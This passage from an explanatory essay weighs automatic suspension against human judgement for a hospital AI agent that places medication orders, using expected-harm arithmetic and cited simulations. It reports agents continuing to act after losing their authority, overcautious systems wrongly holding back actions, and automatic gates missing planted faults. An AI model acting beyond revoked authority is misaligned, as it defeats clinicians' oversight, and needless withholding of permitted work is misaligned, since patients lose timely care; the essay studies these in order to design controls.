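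#### A ward where suspension harms patients

On some wards, taking away the agent's permission is itself dangerous. Suppose one doctor covers four wards at night, and the agent places 40 repeat orders. Six are urgent, such as the next dose of a drug that prevents seizures. If the agent may only write drafts, those six wait an extra hour for a signature, and 1 in 200 such delays causes serious harm. The expected harm from suspension is

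6 × 0.005 = 0.03 cases a night.

By the rule of three, the new version's 500 clean regression cases give a rough upper bound of 0.6% on its rate of serious errors. The expected harm from letting it place orders is then at most

all 40 orders: 40 × 0.006 = 0.24 cases a night

only the six urgent orders: 6 × 0.006 ≈ 0.036 cases a night.

With these illustrative figures, keeping the whole permission could do eight times as much harm as suspending it. Keeping it only for the urgent orders would at worst do slightly more harm than suspending it, and would probably do much less, because the true error rate is likely to be well below the bound. The senior doctor on duty could therefore keep the permission for those orders until morning, record the reason and review each of the six orders as soon as possible.

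Zabolotnii's scheme wouldn't allow this if the hospital's rules required a review first. If no qualified reviewer can respond in time, the agent must defer the action or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval. That rule is sensible where waiting is safe, but on this ward waiting causes the harm. The scheme also requires someone to be responsible for a safe fallback, and here the fallback must get the drug to the patient. A doctor could sign an instruction each evening that lets nurses give the next dose of certain drugs, within fixed limits, when nobody is free to approve it. Patients would get their drugs on time without relying on an untested model.

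### Automatic suspension or human judgement

One argument for automatic suspension is that an agent can place dozens of orders before anyone on the night shift reads an alert. A rule written in advance is also harder to overrule than a tired manager, or than the testers whose unease OpenAI set aside before its GPT-4o update. A third reason is that, in Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents often carried on after losing their authority unless someone told them they had lost it.

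Those who prefer judgement can reply that a rule can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one, and that unnecessary caution also leads to deaths. Another of Chang's simulations, with 240 people to rescue per mission, compared a system that checked conditions every ten minutes with one that checked whenever new information might change a decision. The second system acted on outdated information in 0.063% of cases, versus 0.215% for the first. But it also wrongly held back about 4.5 actions per mission, while the first held back none, and it completed 4.35 fewer rescues per mission, a statistically significant difference.

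Automatic rules also miss changes they weren't written to detect. Zabolotnii tested a strict set of gates for programming agents on cases that another company's model had written without information about how the gates worked. The gates let through 35 of 79 planted faults. A hospital that relied entirely on automatic suspension would have the same weakness, so a pharmacist who notices odd drafts from the agent must be able to suspend it even if every version number matches.

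The two approaches suit different decisions. Software should make the first reduction in permissions, because it acts quickly and a person can soon reverse the change. It should normally limit the agent to drafting rather than switch it off, with exceptions written beforehand for wards where delay is dangerous. People should decide when to restore a permission, because that requires weighing evidence beyond the version number. A senior clinician should be able to overrule a suspension, but only for a named ward and a fixed number of hours, and the committee should review every decision to do so. If clinicians overrule the same suspension every week, either the rule is too broad or the hospital has too few people on duty to work safely without the agent.
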